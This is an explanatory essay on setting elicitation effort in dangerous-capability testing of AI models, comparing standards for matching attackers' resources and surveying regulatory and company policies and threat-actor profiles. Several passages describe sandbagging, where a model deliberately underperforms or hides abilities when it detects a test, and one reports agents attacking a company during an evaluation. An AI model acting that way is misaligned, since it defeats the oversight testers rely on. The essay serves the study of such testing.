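# How much effort a test of dangerous AI capabilities should spend to match what real attackers could do

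## What elicitation is and why its effort has to be chosen

Elicitation is the work people do on an AI model after its training to get the best performance out of it. They might reword a request, connect the model to a search engine, let it try a problem fifty times, or train it a little further on examples. Elicitation matters most in dangerous-capability testing, where a developer or a government institute tries to find out whether a model could help someone spread a disease or break into a company's network. If testers put little work into elicitation, a model can score much lower than it would for someone who put in more. One common rule is that testers should set their effort according to the skill, money, tools and time of the people who might misuse the model.

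### From a test to a decision

Testers cannot run the catastrophe itself, so they use stand-ins. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a biological weapon. Testers cannot check whether an amateur could build one with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps that amateur pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. The paper also lists open questions whose answers a human marks, practical jobs that the model attempts on a computer by itself, and trials with human participants. The trials measure uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task (or a harmless imitation of it) with the model than without it.

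A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. Shah and colleagues place it where access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. The developer then picks a test score to represent that level. If the model scores lower, the developer can argue that it needs no special protection because it could not do the damage anyway. If the model reaches the score, the developer can no longer argue this and has to train the model to refuse, monitor customers, restrict access, guard the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) more closely, or keep the model in-house. Developers also revise their thresholds. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated ones for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical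 weapons.

Not every model needs the most expensive tests. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a series of increasingly expensive tests. A developer can first compare the new model with an older one it has already judged safe. If the new model is clearly stronger, the developer can test it for a particular skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts think attackers need but lack. The most expensive option is to simulate a large part of an attack, with one group of novices using the model and another working without it.

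OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 in November 2026 shows the steps from testing to release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, groups its tests by the relevant threshold, with one set for the High level in biology and another for Critical, the level above. The commentator Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's conclusion that both versions met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry, and that the Astra version also met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI released both with what it described as its strongest safeguards yet.

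A model that completes the task in such a test has shown that it can do it, unless the answer leaked or the scoring had a bug, whereas a failure shows only that the model fails under the testers' particular way of asking. Yet a developer relies on that failure when it releases a model without extra safeguards.

### The techniques, roughly by cost

The easiest technique is prompting. Testers ask the model to plan first or to reason step by step, or they show it a few solved examples. Anyone can do this, though it helps to know the subject. The next easiest is giving the model tools, such as a command line, a programming environment, or internet access. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists both techniques and most of the other methods in use.

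Testers can also let the model try several times and keep the best result. A common measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so a model that succeeds one time in ten will succeed at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time. The catch is recognising the good attempt. A hacker sees at once when a break-in has worked. A novice holding ten different laboratory protocols may have no means of telling which one is right.

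A scaffold is software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. It may keep notes for the model, feed error messages back to it, or have several copies of the model criticise one another's work. Good scaffolds take skilled programmers some time to build, and they multiply the computation each task uses.

Fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights, is usually the most demanding method because it requires suitable data, some knowledge of machine learning, and access to the weights or to a service that adjusts them. It can remove a model's trained refusals or improve a skill, though improving a skill may not always count as elicitation. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes an already reachable behaviour more likely from training that extends what the model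 can reach, and warns that training on sufficiently good demonstrations may do the latter. A tester who fine-tunes on experts' solutions may therefore be measuring what those solutions added as well as what the model could already do. An attacker with the same demonstrations would get the same improved model, so the result is still relevant to risk, but it is little evidence of what an attacker who could never obtain them could do.

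Which of these techniques an outsider can use depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, alter them and run them without supervision. Outsiders can therefore use any technique they are able to carry out, and the developer cannot take the model back. Unless someone steals the weights, users of a closed model can reach it only through the developer's service. They can still write prompts, build scaffolds and make repeated attempts, but the developer can watch for misuse, cut off their access and decide whether to offer fine-tuning.

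In an invented example, a developer sets its threshold at solving 50 out of 100 practice hacking problems, and three testers give the same model the same problems. The first pastes each problem into a chat window once, and the model solves 12. The second adds a command line, asks the model for a plan, and allows five attempts at each problem, and the model solves 37. The third spends a month on a scaffold and fine-tunes the model on solved problems from elsewhere, and the model solves 61. The first two testers would report the model as below the threshold and the third as above it, even though all three calculated their scores correctly, because a score depends on how the testers set up the test as well as on the model.

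If a real attacker could do what the third tester did, the first two have under-elicited the model, which means they reported a lower capability than the attacker could get from it. This gap can be wide. Shah and colleagues cite 2024 work by Glazunov and Brand, who used tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques to raise a model's performance on a published set of cybersecurity tests by up to twenty times.

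### Where the worry came from

Two documents from the period just after GPT-4 set out the problem. The earlier one, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), tried to measure it. The paper reviewed published techniques for improving a model after training and converted each improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This gain is C′/C, where C is the computation used to train the model and C′ is the estimated training computation a model would need to reach, without the technique, the score the original model gets with it.

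Toolformer, a fairly small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, illustrates the method. It beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was at least 20. The table gives one example of each technique from the survey.

| Technique | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training computation | Cost of each use, against the plain model |
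|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | About 0.1% | Same |
| Several attempts | A second model picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Scaffold | An agent that explores and reviews many lines of attack | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
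| Fine-tuning | Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science benchmarks, over 67 on mathematics | About 10% | Same |

Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than a twentyfold increase. (AISI, apparently drawing on the same survey, gives the range as "between five and twenty times", but most of the survey's figures are lower bounds.) Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computation for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so fine-tuning it would typically cost less than $500,000, and sometimes less than $5,000. A great many organisations that could not afford to train such a model could therefore afford to improve one.

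The individual figures are less reliable than the general picture. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their numbers from papers whose authors had reason to choose flattering benchmarks. A gain can also be large because extra training does little for that benchmark, rather than because the technique does a lot. One of their estimation methods gave a multiple of 1,200,000 for fine-tuning combined with majority voting on a mathematics test, and they called some of the results implausibly high. The models date from 2023 or before, so the multiples may not hold for current ones. Davidson and colleagues also counted only computation, not human labour. One technique needed almost no extra computation but 800,000 human judgements on individual steps of reasoning, which at five seconds each is over a thousand hours of work.

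In March 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published guidelines that asked testers to work actively on elicitation, for three reasons. First, someone might modify the model after its developer releases the weights, a thief steals them, or an employee misuses them. Second, even if the weights are secure, a widely available model will have many users trying many ideas, and it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompts and tools will achieve. Third, a developer could adjust a model to fail the specific tasks in a test while keeping nearly all of the underlying ability, which is harder to do when testers work to improve the model's performance. METR also suggested that testers could check their whole procedure by running it on a model trained to seem weak unless it sees a password, and finding out whether they recover its full ability without the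 password.

METR's guidelines asked testers for basic fine-tuning and the best available scaffold and tools, not everything an attacker might try, and then for a close look at the failures that remained. Some failures are spurious, such as when the software cuts off half the instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it submits an answer without checking it, despite having plenty of its allowance left. Anyone could remove these with a little more work, so testers may fix them or count the run as a success. Other failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix, and they count as real if serious attempts to solve them on practice tasks have failed. A test with moderate effort can therefore approximate the result of a larger one. Sorting the failures takes judgement, as METR acknowledged. It had not yet carried out a full test by this method,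 and it described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

### Why "as hard as possible" is not an answer

Davidson and colleagues concluded that testers should use the best techniques available and treat the result as a lower bound. This doesn't specify how much work to do, because there is no visible point at which improvements stop. In one case from their survey, a small coding model given a million attempts at each problem beat a model trained with about 100 times as much computation but given only a thousand attempts. METR conceded in a footnote that if another team tried 100 different strategies, one of them might produce a large gain within a week. Shah and colleagues say that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task, and that how much elicitation a test needs "remains an open question".

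Even a perfect score does not show the most a model can do. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and the institute still presented its results as the model's minimum capabilities. Testers also have less time than users. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), on an outside assessment of the same model's biological risks, records access on 26 October and a final report on 13 November, less than three weeks later. The public has had the model since 17 November, and users will keep finding new prompts and tools as long as they have access.

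Even if a tester could afford unlimited effort, the result could overstate the danger. Suppose the third tester in the invented example had used a large company's best engineers and a private collection of expert solutions. The score of 61 would then show what the model can do for that company, but perhaps not what it can do for anyone likely to attack a hospital. A developer that acted on the score might withhold a useful model to stop an attacker who does not exist. The Frontier Model Forum warns against both this error and its opposite, and bases sufficient effort on what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve.

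AISI notes that those adversaries vary in their technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, in the subject knowledge they need to write good prompts and judge the answers, and in the computation they can pay for. A student with a chatbot subscription, a criminal group that can hire programmers and a state laboratory could get results as far apart as 12, 37 and 61 from the same model. Testers therefore have to decide which adversary their test represents before they can decide how much effort to spend.

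## What it means to match an attacker's effort

After choosing an adversary, testers must decide how their effort should compare with that adversary's. A threat actor is a person or group who might use the model to cause severe harm, and elicitation effort is the money, computation, skilled labour and time that testers put into elicitation. Under the matching standard, the testers' effort should equal what the relevant threat actors could apply. Under the exceeding standard, testers should be at least as capable as every actor they stand in for, with some margin. Under the ceiling standard, they should look for the highest performance the model can attain, regardless of who could reach it.

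In the invented example of the 100 hacking problems, the model is below the developer's threshold of 50 by two of these standards and above it by the third. The three testers scored 12, 37 and 61. Suppose the developer is worried about a lone hacker who can connect the model to a command line and pay for five attempts at each problem, but can't build a scaffold or fine-tune anything. The tester who scored 37 worked about as hard as this hacker could, so the model is below the threshold by the matching standard. A tester following the exceeding standard might allow twenty attempts, add a simple scaffold and score 44, which is still below. The ceiling is at least 61, because one tester has already scored that, so the model is above the threshold by the ceiling standard.

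### The claim in symbols

Let r be a bundle of resources, and let c(r) be the best performance that someone with those resources could obtain from the model on a given test. Let T be the score that represents the capability threshold, A the set of actors the developer is worried about, and r_a the resources of actor a. The matching claim is then

c(r_a) < T for every actor a in A

The ceiling claim is that c(r) < T for every possible r, whoever the actors are. Someone with extra resources can always leave them unused, so c never falls as resources grow. A developer who established the ceiling claim would also establish the matching claim for any set of actors. The reverse doesn't hold, as the hacker example shows.

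A developer who follows the exceeding standard makes the same claim about the actors as one who follows the matching standard, but backs it with a stronger test. If the testers have resources s that are at least as great as r_a in every respect, then

c(r_a) ≤ c(s) ≤ c_max

where c_max is the ceiling. A team stronger than the attackers therefore gets an upper limit on what the attackers can do and a lower limit on what the model can do. This holds for the best result the team could get with its resources, though, and a real team may get less. It might overlook a trick that a weaker but luckier attacker finds. The room to spare is there partly to cover such misses.

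Attackers' resources also come in several kinds, and having a lot of one does not always make up for lacking another. Model performance varies with prompts, tools, scaffolds, time and the user's expertise, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. Suppose one criminal group has $50,000 for computation and nobody who understands machine learning, while another has $2,000 and two good engineers. Neither group is stronger in every respect, so a developer who wants to match both needs two tests.

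The developer could instead run a single test with $50,000 and two engineers. If the model stays below the threshold, the result rules out both groups. If the model reaches it, the developer learns only that the model is dangerous with that combination of money and staff, which neither group has. The developer would then have to run the two separate tests, or add safeguards without knowing whether it needs them.

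### Four things the claim leaves open

Whether a test matched attackers' effort depends on which attackers are considered, the resources each is assumed to have, the threshold and the date. For cyberattacks, Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that developers state the assumptions behind their threat models (their accounts of who might attack and how). These include the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and the range of attackers, from novices to "advanced persistent threat groups", well-organised teams that can stay inside a network for a long time. Without these details, an outsider cannot check a developer's claim that its effort matched the attackers'.

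The number of attackers matters as well as their type. When thousands of amateurs will have a model, it is safer for the developer to treat them as one actor with a great deal of labour than to match its test to one typical amateur. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse the model and each has a 0.2% chance of finding a technique that lifts it over the threshold. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%, but a test team that works only as hard as one of these people would almost certainly miss the technique. If the person who finds it posts it online, the others can use it too.

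To estimate attackers' resources, a developer has to decide whether to count what they own, what they could buy or borrow, or what they would be willing to spend. A government could outspend any test team, but it might see no reason to spend much on a model when it already employs experts. Much of what attackers use is free, because researchers publish their scaffolds and prompts. Access to the model's weights is another resource, so the developer also has to decide whether to consider attackers who could steal them.

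The threshold often specifies who the attacker is. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it gives meaningful help to novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) in creating known threats. One way for a model to reach the Critical level is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A test with novices therefore provides little evidence about the Critical level, however well the developer has matched the novices' resources. In cybersecurity, both routes to Critical describe a model that finds and carries out attacks with little or no human guidance, so the attacker's hacking skill hardly matters, though their computing budget still does. The definition from Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind refers only to "someone's" ability to cause severe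 harm, so a developer using it also has to specify who the attacker is.

Developers also have to decide how much harm counts. The Preparedness Framework sets the bar at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with European and Californian rules, includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Attackers who could not kill thousands might still kill more than 50 people, so the lower figure should bring weaker actors into the set. However, the top two biological tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework* repeat the Preparedness Framework's thresholds almost word for word.

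The date matters because both sides of the claim change over time. A better scaffold published in March raises what people can get from a model that a developer tested in October, so c(r) should also include a date. An attacker's budget also buys more as computation gets cheaper. If the price halved every year, $10,000 would buy in two years what $40,000 buys now. A developer can therefore match attackers when it releases a model and fall behind them later, even if the weights stay the same.

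### A test team that stands in for the attacker

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, gives the clearest statement of the standard that testers should exceed an attacker's effort. It defines human-bounding elicitation as work that puts an upper limit on how dangerous a human adversary could make a model by prompting it, building a scaffold for it or fine-tuning it. Testers can't use real attackers, such as terrorists, so they use a team of their own. The limit is sound if that team is at least as dangerous as the attackers it replaces.

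The essay's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably has more people than all the likely lone wolves put together, and each member is probably more skilled. Comparing the team with the whole pool of attackers accounts for how many attackers there are. It also makes the question fairly concrete, because a developer can compare the number and qualifications of its testers with an estimate of the attackers. The estimate is the weak part, since the developer has to guess how many lone wolves there are and how skilled they are.

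Redwood Research grants that no developer could assemble a team more capable than everyone in the world who experiments with AI models. But it argues that the contractors can keep up with the terrorists they stand in for, because both can use the methods that this wider community publishes. The developer then has to repeat the test as methods improve, and it can act on the results as long as the model stays on its own secure servers. Once it has published the weights, a later test can show that the danger has grown, but the developer can no longer do anything about it. A developer planning to publish the weights would therefore need to allow for future methods beforehand, and these are much harder to estimate than the skills of today's attackers.

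Redwood Research calls elicitation an upper bound, while OpenAI says that it treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". These descriptions are compatible because a strong team's best result can be both an upper limit on what today's weaker attackers could get from the model and a lower limit on what the model will do once people have better scaffolds. A developer would be wrong to present a limit on one set of attackers at one date as a limit on the model.

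A separate problem is that the model itself may do worse in the test than in real use, because something in the inputs it receives after release could unlock dangerous behaviour that the test did not bring out. The essay treats this separately, as generalization-bounding elicitation. One case is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms when someone is testing it. This problem is easy to confuse with matching an attacker's effort because testers use many of the same techniques for both, including fine-tuning and scaffolds.

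Comparing the test team's labour and skills with an attacker's does not help answer this second question. Suppose a model recognises tests and hides its ability to write malicious code. A hundred contractors might fail to draw the ability out, while a single criminal gets it by using the model on a real target. The team's result would be too low even though it had more of every resource than the criminal. If the model instead hid the ability from everybody, the criminal would do no better than the testers, and their result would hold until someone found a way round the hiding. Testers therefore need separate evidence that a model is not behaving differently because of the test. OpenAI treats this kind of hiding, known as sandbagging, as a separate research topic. It says it might respond either with elicitation that overcomes the sandbagging or by assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's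 true performance.

### What the European Code requires

The most detailed public rule is in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's July 2025 Code of Practice. Companies can sign the Code voluntarily as a way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies only to the most advanced general-purpose models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

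Appendix 3 requires companies to use "at least a state-of-the-art level" of elicitation, with techniques that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, including sandbagging. Its examples include more computation for each answer, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts. Companies must at least match both the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in the risk scenario they are assessing and the way they expect people to use the model.

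The requirement about expected use covers attackers who gain access to tools they could not have built. Suppose a company plans to sell its model inside a programming assistant with an excellent scaffold. A criminal who could never have built that scaffold can subscribe to the assistant, so a test based on the criminal's own skills would be too weak. The requirement also covers harms that involve no attacker, such as loss of control over a model, which the Code lists as a systemic risk. In that case there is no misuse actor to match, so testers have to reproduce the tools and scaffold in the product. Companies have to consider the products they are planning, and also known products built on similar models, unless they can rule out a similar use of their own model.

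The effort s must reach the highest of three levels: the state of the art, the attackers' capability and the expected use. The state of the art will usually be far above the capability of a student or an amateur hacker, so a company that follows the Code will exceed what such people can do. For a government laboratory with unpublished methods, the attackers' capability may be the highest of the three, and the Code then requires testers to match it but states no margin above that. Matching attackers is therefore a minimum under the Code, and in many cases one of the other two requirements will determine how much effort testers need.

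The glossary goes further, towards the ceiling standard. It describes the purpose of elicitation as accurately measuring "the full range" of a model's capabilities "that can likely be attained", without mentioning attackers. The word "likely" means the search need not be endless, but the glossary doesn't specify how likely, or attained by whom. If a company relied on the clause on misuse actors to do the minimum, a regulator could cite the glossary to ask for more.

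The European Commission's Code also says that the test team should have enough computation for long and repeated runs, enough staff, engineers who can find software bugs or refusals that artificially lower the score, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. That figure is based on the time testers need to design, run and analyse a test, but an attacker may have many months. Testers who want to match such an attacker will have to make up the difference with more people or computation, where possible. All this applies to the full assessment a company carries out before putting a model on the market. Quicker checks during development do not have to meet the standards in Appendix 3.

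Companies still have a lot of freedom in how they apply the rule. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, compared what they reported about their 2025 models with the Code. OpenAI had reported a pass@12 score for GPT-5 on hacking challenges, while Google DeepMind had reported 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either figure could match some attacker's effort, but readers can't judge that without knowing which attacker the company had in mind and why that attacker would stop after 12 or 50 attempts.

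### What companies have promised

OpenAI's version of the matching standard is aimed at the strongest attackers it expects. Its tests are supposed to approximate the full capability that "the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract", and its measures are meant to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". The company says it will use the model's most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best scaffolds available at the time. Using the best scaffolds may take its tests past what many attackers could do. But "approximate" leaves room for tests to fall somewhat short of attackers' efforts, whereas "at least match" in the Code only allows tests to equal or exceed them.

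The policy also ties effort to the access outsiders will have, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do if OpenAI plans to release the weights. This fits the matching standard, but it means a conclusion about a closed model may depend on nobody stealing the weights. A thief with the weights could try more things, including fine-tuning, so a test without fine-tuning would no longer match what an attacker could do.

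OpenAI published this sentence about the high end of expected elicitation in April 2025, and it still appears to be the company's rule for simulating attackers. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the framework would change. The changes it described were to monitoring, containment and the training of models to behave as intended, which concern what a model might do by itself more than what an attacker could get out of it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which rated Astra as Critical in September, linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. The company was still using the same rating in November for a specialised hacking model, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported. Later that month,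 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new procedures such as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and again focused mostly on the models' behaviour and containment.

OpenAI also presents its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of the framework that the European Code calls for. In it, OpenAI repeats that one round of elicitation gives only a lower bound, and says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model was. For models that the Code covers, a test that only approximated the attackers' effort could satisfy the Preparedness Framework but fall short of the Code if it used less effort than attackers would or left out the scaffold of a planned product.

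Some policies let testers use fewer resources than attackers would and estimate what attackers could achieve with more. Under Microsoft's February 2025 framework, testers are to extrapolate from the resources they used to those available to the actors in its threat models. Anthropic's October 2024 policy similarly described giving researchers enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers. Both policies still apply the matching standard, because the conclusion is about what attackers could achieve, but the evidence is an extrapolation, since nobody has run the test at the attackers' level.

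Suppose testers spend $10, then $100, then $1,000 on computation, and the model scores 20, 28 and 36. Each tenfold increase has added 8 points. If that continues, an attacker with $10,000 would reach 44, and one with $100,000 would reach 52, which is over a threshold of 50. The testers can estimate this by spending about a hundredth of the larger sum, but the pattern might not hold, because a model can suddenly start solving a whole class of problems or run out of ones it can solve. The method works best for resources that testers can increase in regular steps. It is much less clear how to plot an advantage such as twenty years of laboratory experience.

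The word "realistic" in Anthropic's sentence allows the company to leave out attackers who are possible but improbable. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, is built around a safety roadmap and Risk Reports, with provisions for outside review. The older sentence is still a good example of the matching standard in a company policy, but it should not be taken as Anthropic's current promise.

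Meta replaced its earlier framework in April 2026 with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (Meta, 2026) calls a "significantly updated and more rigorous version". The new framework's threat scenarios include both state and non-state actors. Matching every state would require specialists, equipment and secret knowledge that few companies could assemble, and in practice the test would come close to a search for the model's ceiling. A test that matched only the non-state actors might take anything from an afternoon with a chatbot to months of work by a professional team. For either category, testers need a much fuller description of the attacker to set a budget and decide whom to hire.

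## Describing the attacker: skill, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time

A threat actor profile lists an attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. Many AI companies' policies give a much shorter description, such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". Testers can't tell from "low-skilled" whether the attacker can write code, how long they would leave a model running, or how many attempts they could pay for.

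### How companies describe attackers

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) surveys the safety policies that twelve AI developers had published by April 2026. It collects every description of an attacker in those policies, for both cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

One of the most specific descriptions came from Magic, a company that develops coding models. Its 2024 policy describes a malicious actor with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate who, after three months and $1 million of computation, has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Testers can match this attacker by recruiting good students, or by writing prompts and software to the standard a good student would reach, with a $1 million computing budget and a three-month limit. They would still have to guess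 whether the student has accomplices, or extra money for stolen passwords or ready-made hacking tools.

Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for either kind of harm. Most of the others gave partial descriptions. Google DeepMind referred to "low to medium resourced actors" for weapons and "well-resourced state actors" for cyberattacks, but did not say how much money either would have. Microsoft gave examples of education, such as a PhD for an expert, which would help testers choose participants but not set a budget. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which release open-weight models, have published little or nothing of this kind.

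Zhang asks whether pass@5 or pass@100 better reflects what an attacker could sustain. A model that breaks into a practice network in 2% of attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and about an 87% chance in 100. A developer could therefore report that a "low-skilled" attacker would probably fail or would probably succeed, depending on how many attempts it assumed, because the label doesn't specify a number.

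Vague descriptions also make companies' results hard to compare. Two developers may both report that their models give attackers little help, while one has a student in mind and the other a professional. Zhang compares this to ratings of firms' environmental and social records. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found that six agencies' ratings had correlations of only 0.38 to 0.71, and traced 38% of the disagreement to the agencies assessing different attributes.

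### Six attributes and their tiers

Zhang's solution is to describe every attacker by the same six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. He wants developers to settle on the attacker's profile before they run a test. The table gives his tiers in plain words.

| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Writes prompts in existing products | Runs own copy of a model | Builds software and workflows around models | Changes a model's weights | Makes technical breakthroughs |
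| Subject knowledge | None | Knows the concepts, can follow a protocol | Some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Works and solves problems independently | Complete mastery, invents new methods |
| Organisation | One person, or two to four sharing all the work | About 4 to 12 people, informal leader | 12 to 30 people with set roles | 30 to 100 people under central command | 100 or more, with lasting institutional memory |
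| Equipment | What the public can get | Restricted resources, through an employer or insider | Own purpose-built facilities | Large facilities that run continuously | (no fifth tier) |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

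Zhang separates skill at using AI models from knowledge of the harmful subject, such as virology or hacking. A professor of virology whose only experience with AI is using a chatbot would be in the lowest tier for skill and near the top for knowledge. He also separates equipment, which attackers already have, from money, which lets them get more.

Subject knowledge affects what an attacker needs from the model. CSIS pictures each attacker on a ladder that already has some rungs, with the model adding others. Instructions for growing a virus help a novice a great deal and a virologist little, and neither gets far without materials and a laboratory. The upper knowledge tiers also depend on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't get just by reading. Zhang draws on Ouagrham-Gormley's research, which identified the need for tacit knowledge as a serious constraint on past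 weapons programmes.

Each tier of organisation adds one feature to the tier below, starting with a leader, then set roles, central command and institutional memory. Zhang took most of these steps from a model of terrorist groups that researchers had applied to 254 cases between 1970 and 2007. A larger organisation can divide the work, pursue several plans at once and recover when one fails.

The six attributes allow 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 profiles, far more than anyone could test. A developer can list the attackers it is worried about and drop any that another attacker on the list equals or exceeds in all six attributes, because extra resources never reduce what an attacker can get from a model.

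### What past attackers spent, and how long they took

Zhang based the money tiers on what attackers had spent, converted to 2026 dollars. His main source is Oftedal's study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The cheapest attack on the scale, the stabbing of the British MP Stephen Timms in 2010, cost the attacker $75 at most. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000. The criminal group Conti, which extorted money by locking victims' computers, spent about $6 million in a year on salaries, tools and services. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin.

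A test budget of $50,000 would therefore exceed the full cost of almost any of the European plots. But few of those plots could have caused harm on the scale of OpenAI's thresholds. Spending is also a poor guide to harm, and a developer that based its budget on the most expensive attack on record would not be matching the deadliest one. The September 11 hijackers killed almost 3,000 people, while Aum Shinrikyo spent over 75 times as much and killed fewer than 20 in its attack on the Tokyo subway.

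The sums also cover different things. The September 11 figure covers one operation, Conti's covers a year's running costs, and Aum Shinrikyo's covers a whole weapons programme. None includes computation for an AI model, so a tester who uses these figures has to guess how much of the money an attacker would spend on a model instead of on travel, wages or chemicals.

For time, Zhang used one source on terrorism and another on hacking. Smith, Gruenwald and Damphousse studied how long terrorists in the United States planned their attacks between 1980 and 2016. Of the 272 cases with usable dates, out of 1,360, a quarter took up to 20 days, a quarter 21 to 95 days, a quarter 96 to 285 days, and the rest longer. About 5% took less than a day, and 98% took three years or less. Zhang also gives 20 to 95 days as the range for the middle half of the cases, which doesn't fit these quarters.

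The hacking figures come from the security company Mandiant, which measures how many days intruders spend inside a network before anyone detects them. The median in 2025 was 14 days. About 42% of intrusions lasted up to a week, and about 12% lasted more than six months. These figures leave out the preparation before a break-in. They also depend on the defenders, since a group caught on the third day may have meant to stay for a year. Zhang accepts that the two sources measure different phases of an attack and treats both as rough guides.

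At least a quarter of the terrorist plots with known dates took more than nine months, while the European Code suggests 20 business days for most tests. Zhang's top tier starts at six months and has no upper limit, so it is little help to testers who want to match attackers this patient.

### RAND's five levels

An older scheme combines an attacker's resources into a single scale. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND defined five levels of operational capacity for people who might steal a model's weights. From weakest to strongest, the levels cover amateurs, opportunistic professionals, criminal syndicates and insiders, standard operations by leading hacking institutions, and top-priority operations by the best institutions.

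At the second level, one person proficient in information security has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. At the fifth level, about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art spend years and up to $1 billion on a single operation, using a state's infrastructure.

Each level has more people, skill, money and time than the one below, which suits a security team that wants to know how strong a thief its defences can stop. The levels suit tests of misuse less well, because many plausible attackers are strong in one respect and weak in another. A trained microbiologist with almost no money doesn't fit any of them. The people who would gain most from a model may also be poor thieves. Google DeepMind's policy notes that the low to medium resourced actors who would get the most help with weapons are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the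 level of RAND's third group. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reuses the five levels for the theft of research ideas.

RAND's scale can still help a developer decide whether a test should include fine-tuning. If the developer's security would stop an opportunistic professional but not a criminal syndicate, the developer should assume that a syndicate could obtain the weights, and include fine-tuning in any test that represents one.

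### One profile turned into a test

Zhang fills in two example profiles. The first is a radicalised graduate student in microbiology, who works alone with access to a shared university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and has pursued the plan for several months. The second is a criminal group of five people with an informal leader, rented servers and commercially available hacking tools. The group has between $50,000 and $1 million, wants a quick payoff and spends at most a week on each operation.

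The student and the criminals need different tests, even though someone might call both "moderately capable". The student already knows the biology, so Zhang suggests using participants with real expertise to test whether the model helps with planning and logistics. The criminals can build software around a model but know little about their target, so he suggests testing whether the model speeds up research on a target and supplies the hacking knowledge they lack.

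The table translates the description of the criminal group into settings for a test of a closed model. The tiers are Zhang's, but the settings and exact sums are invented to show the method.

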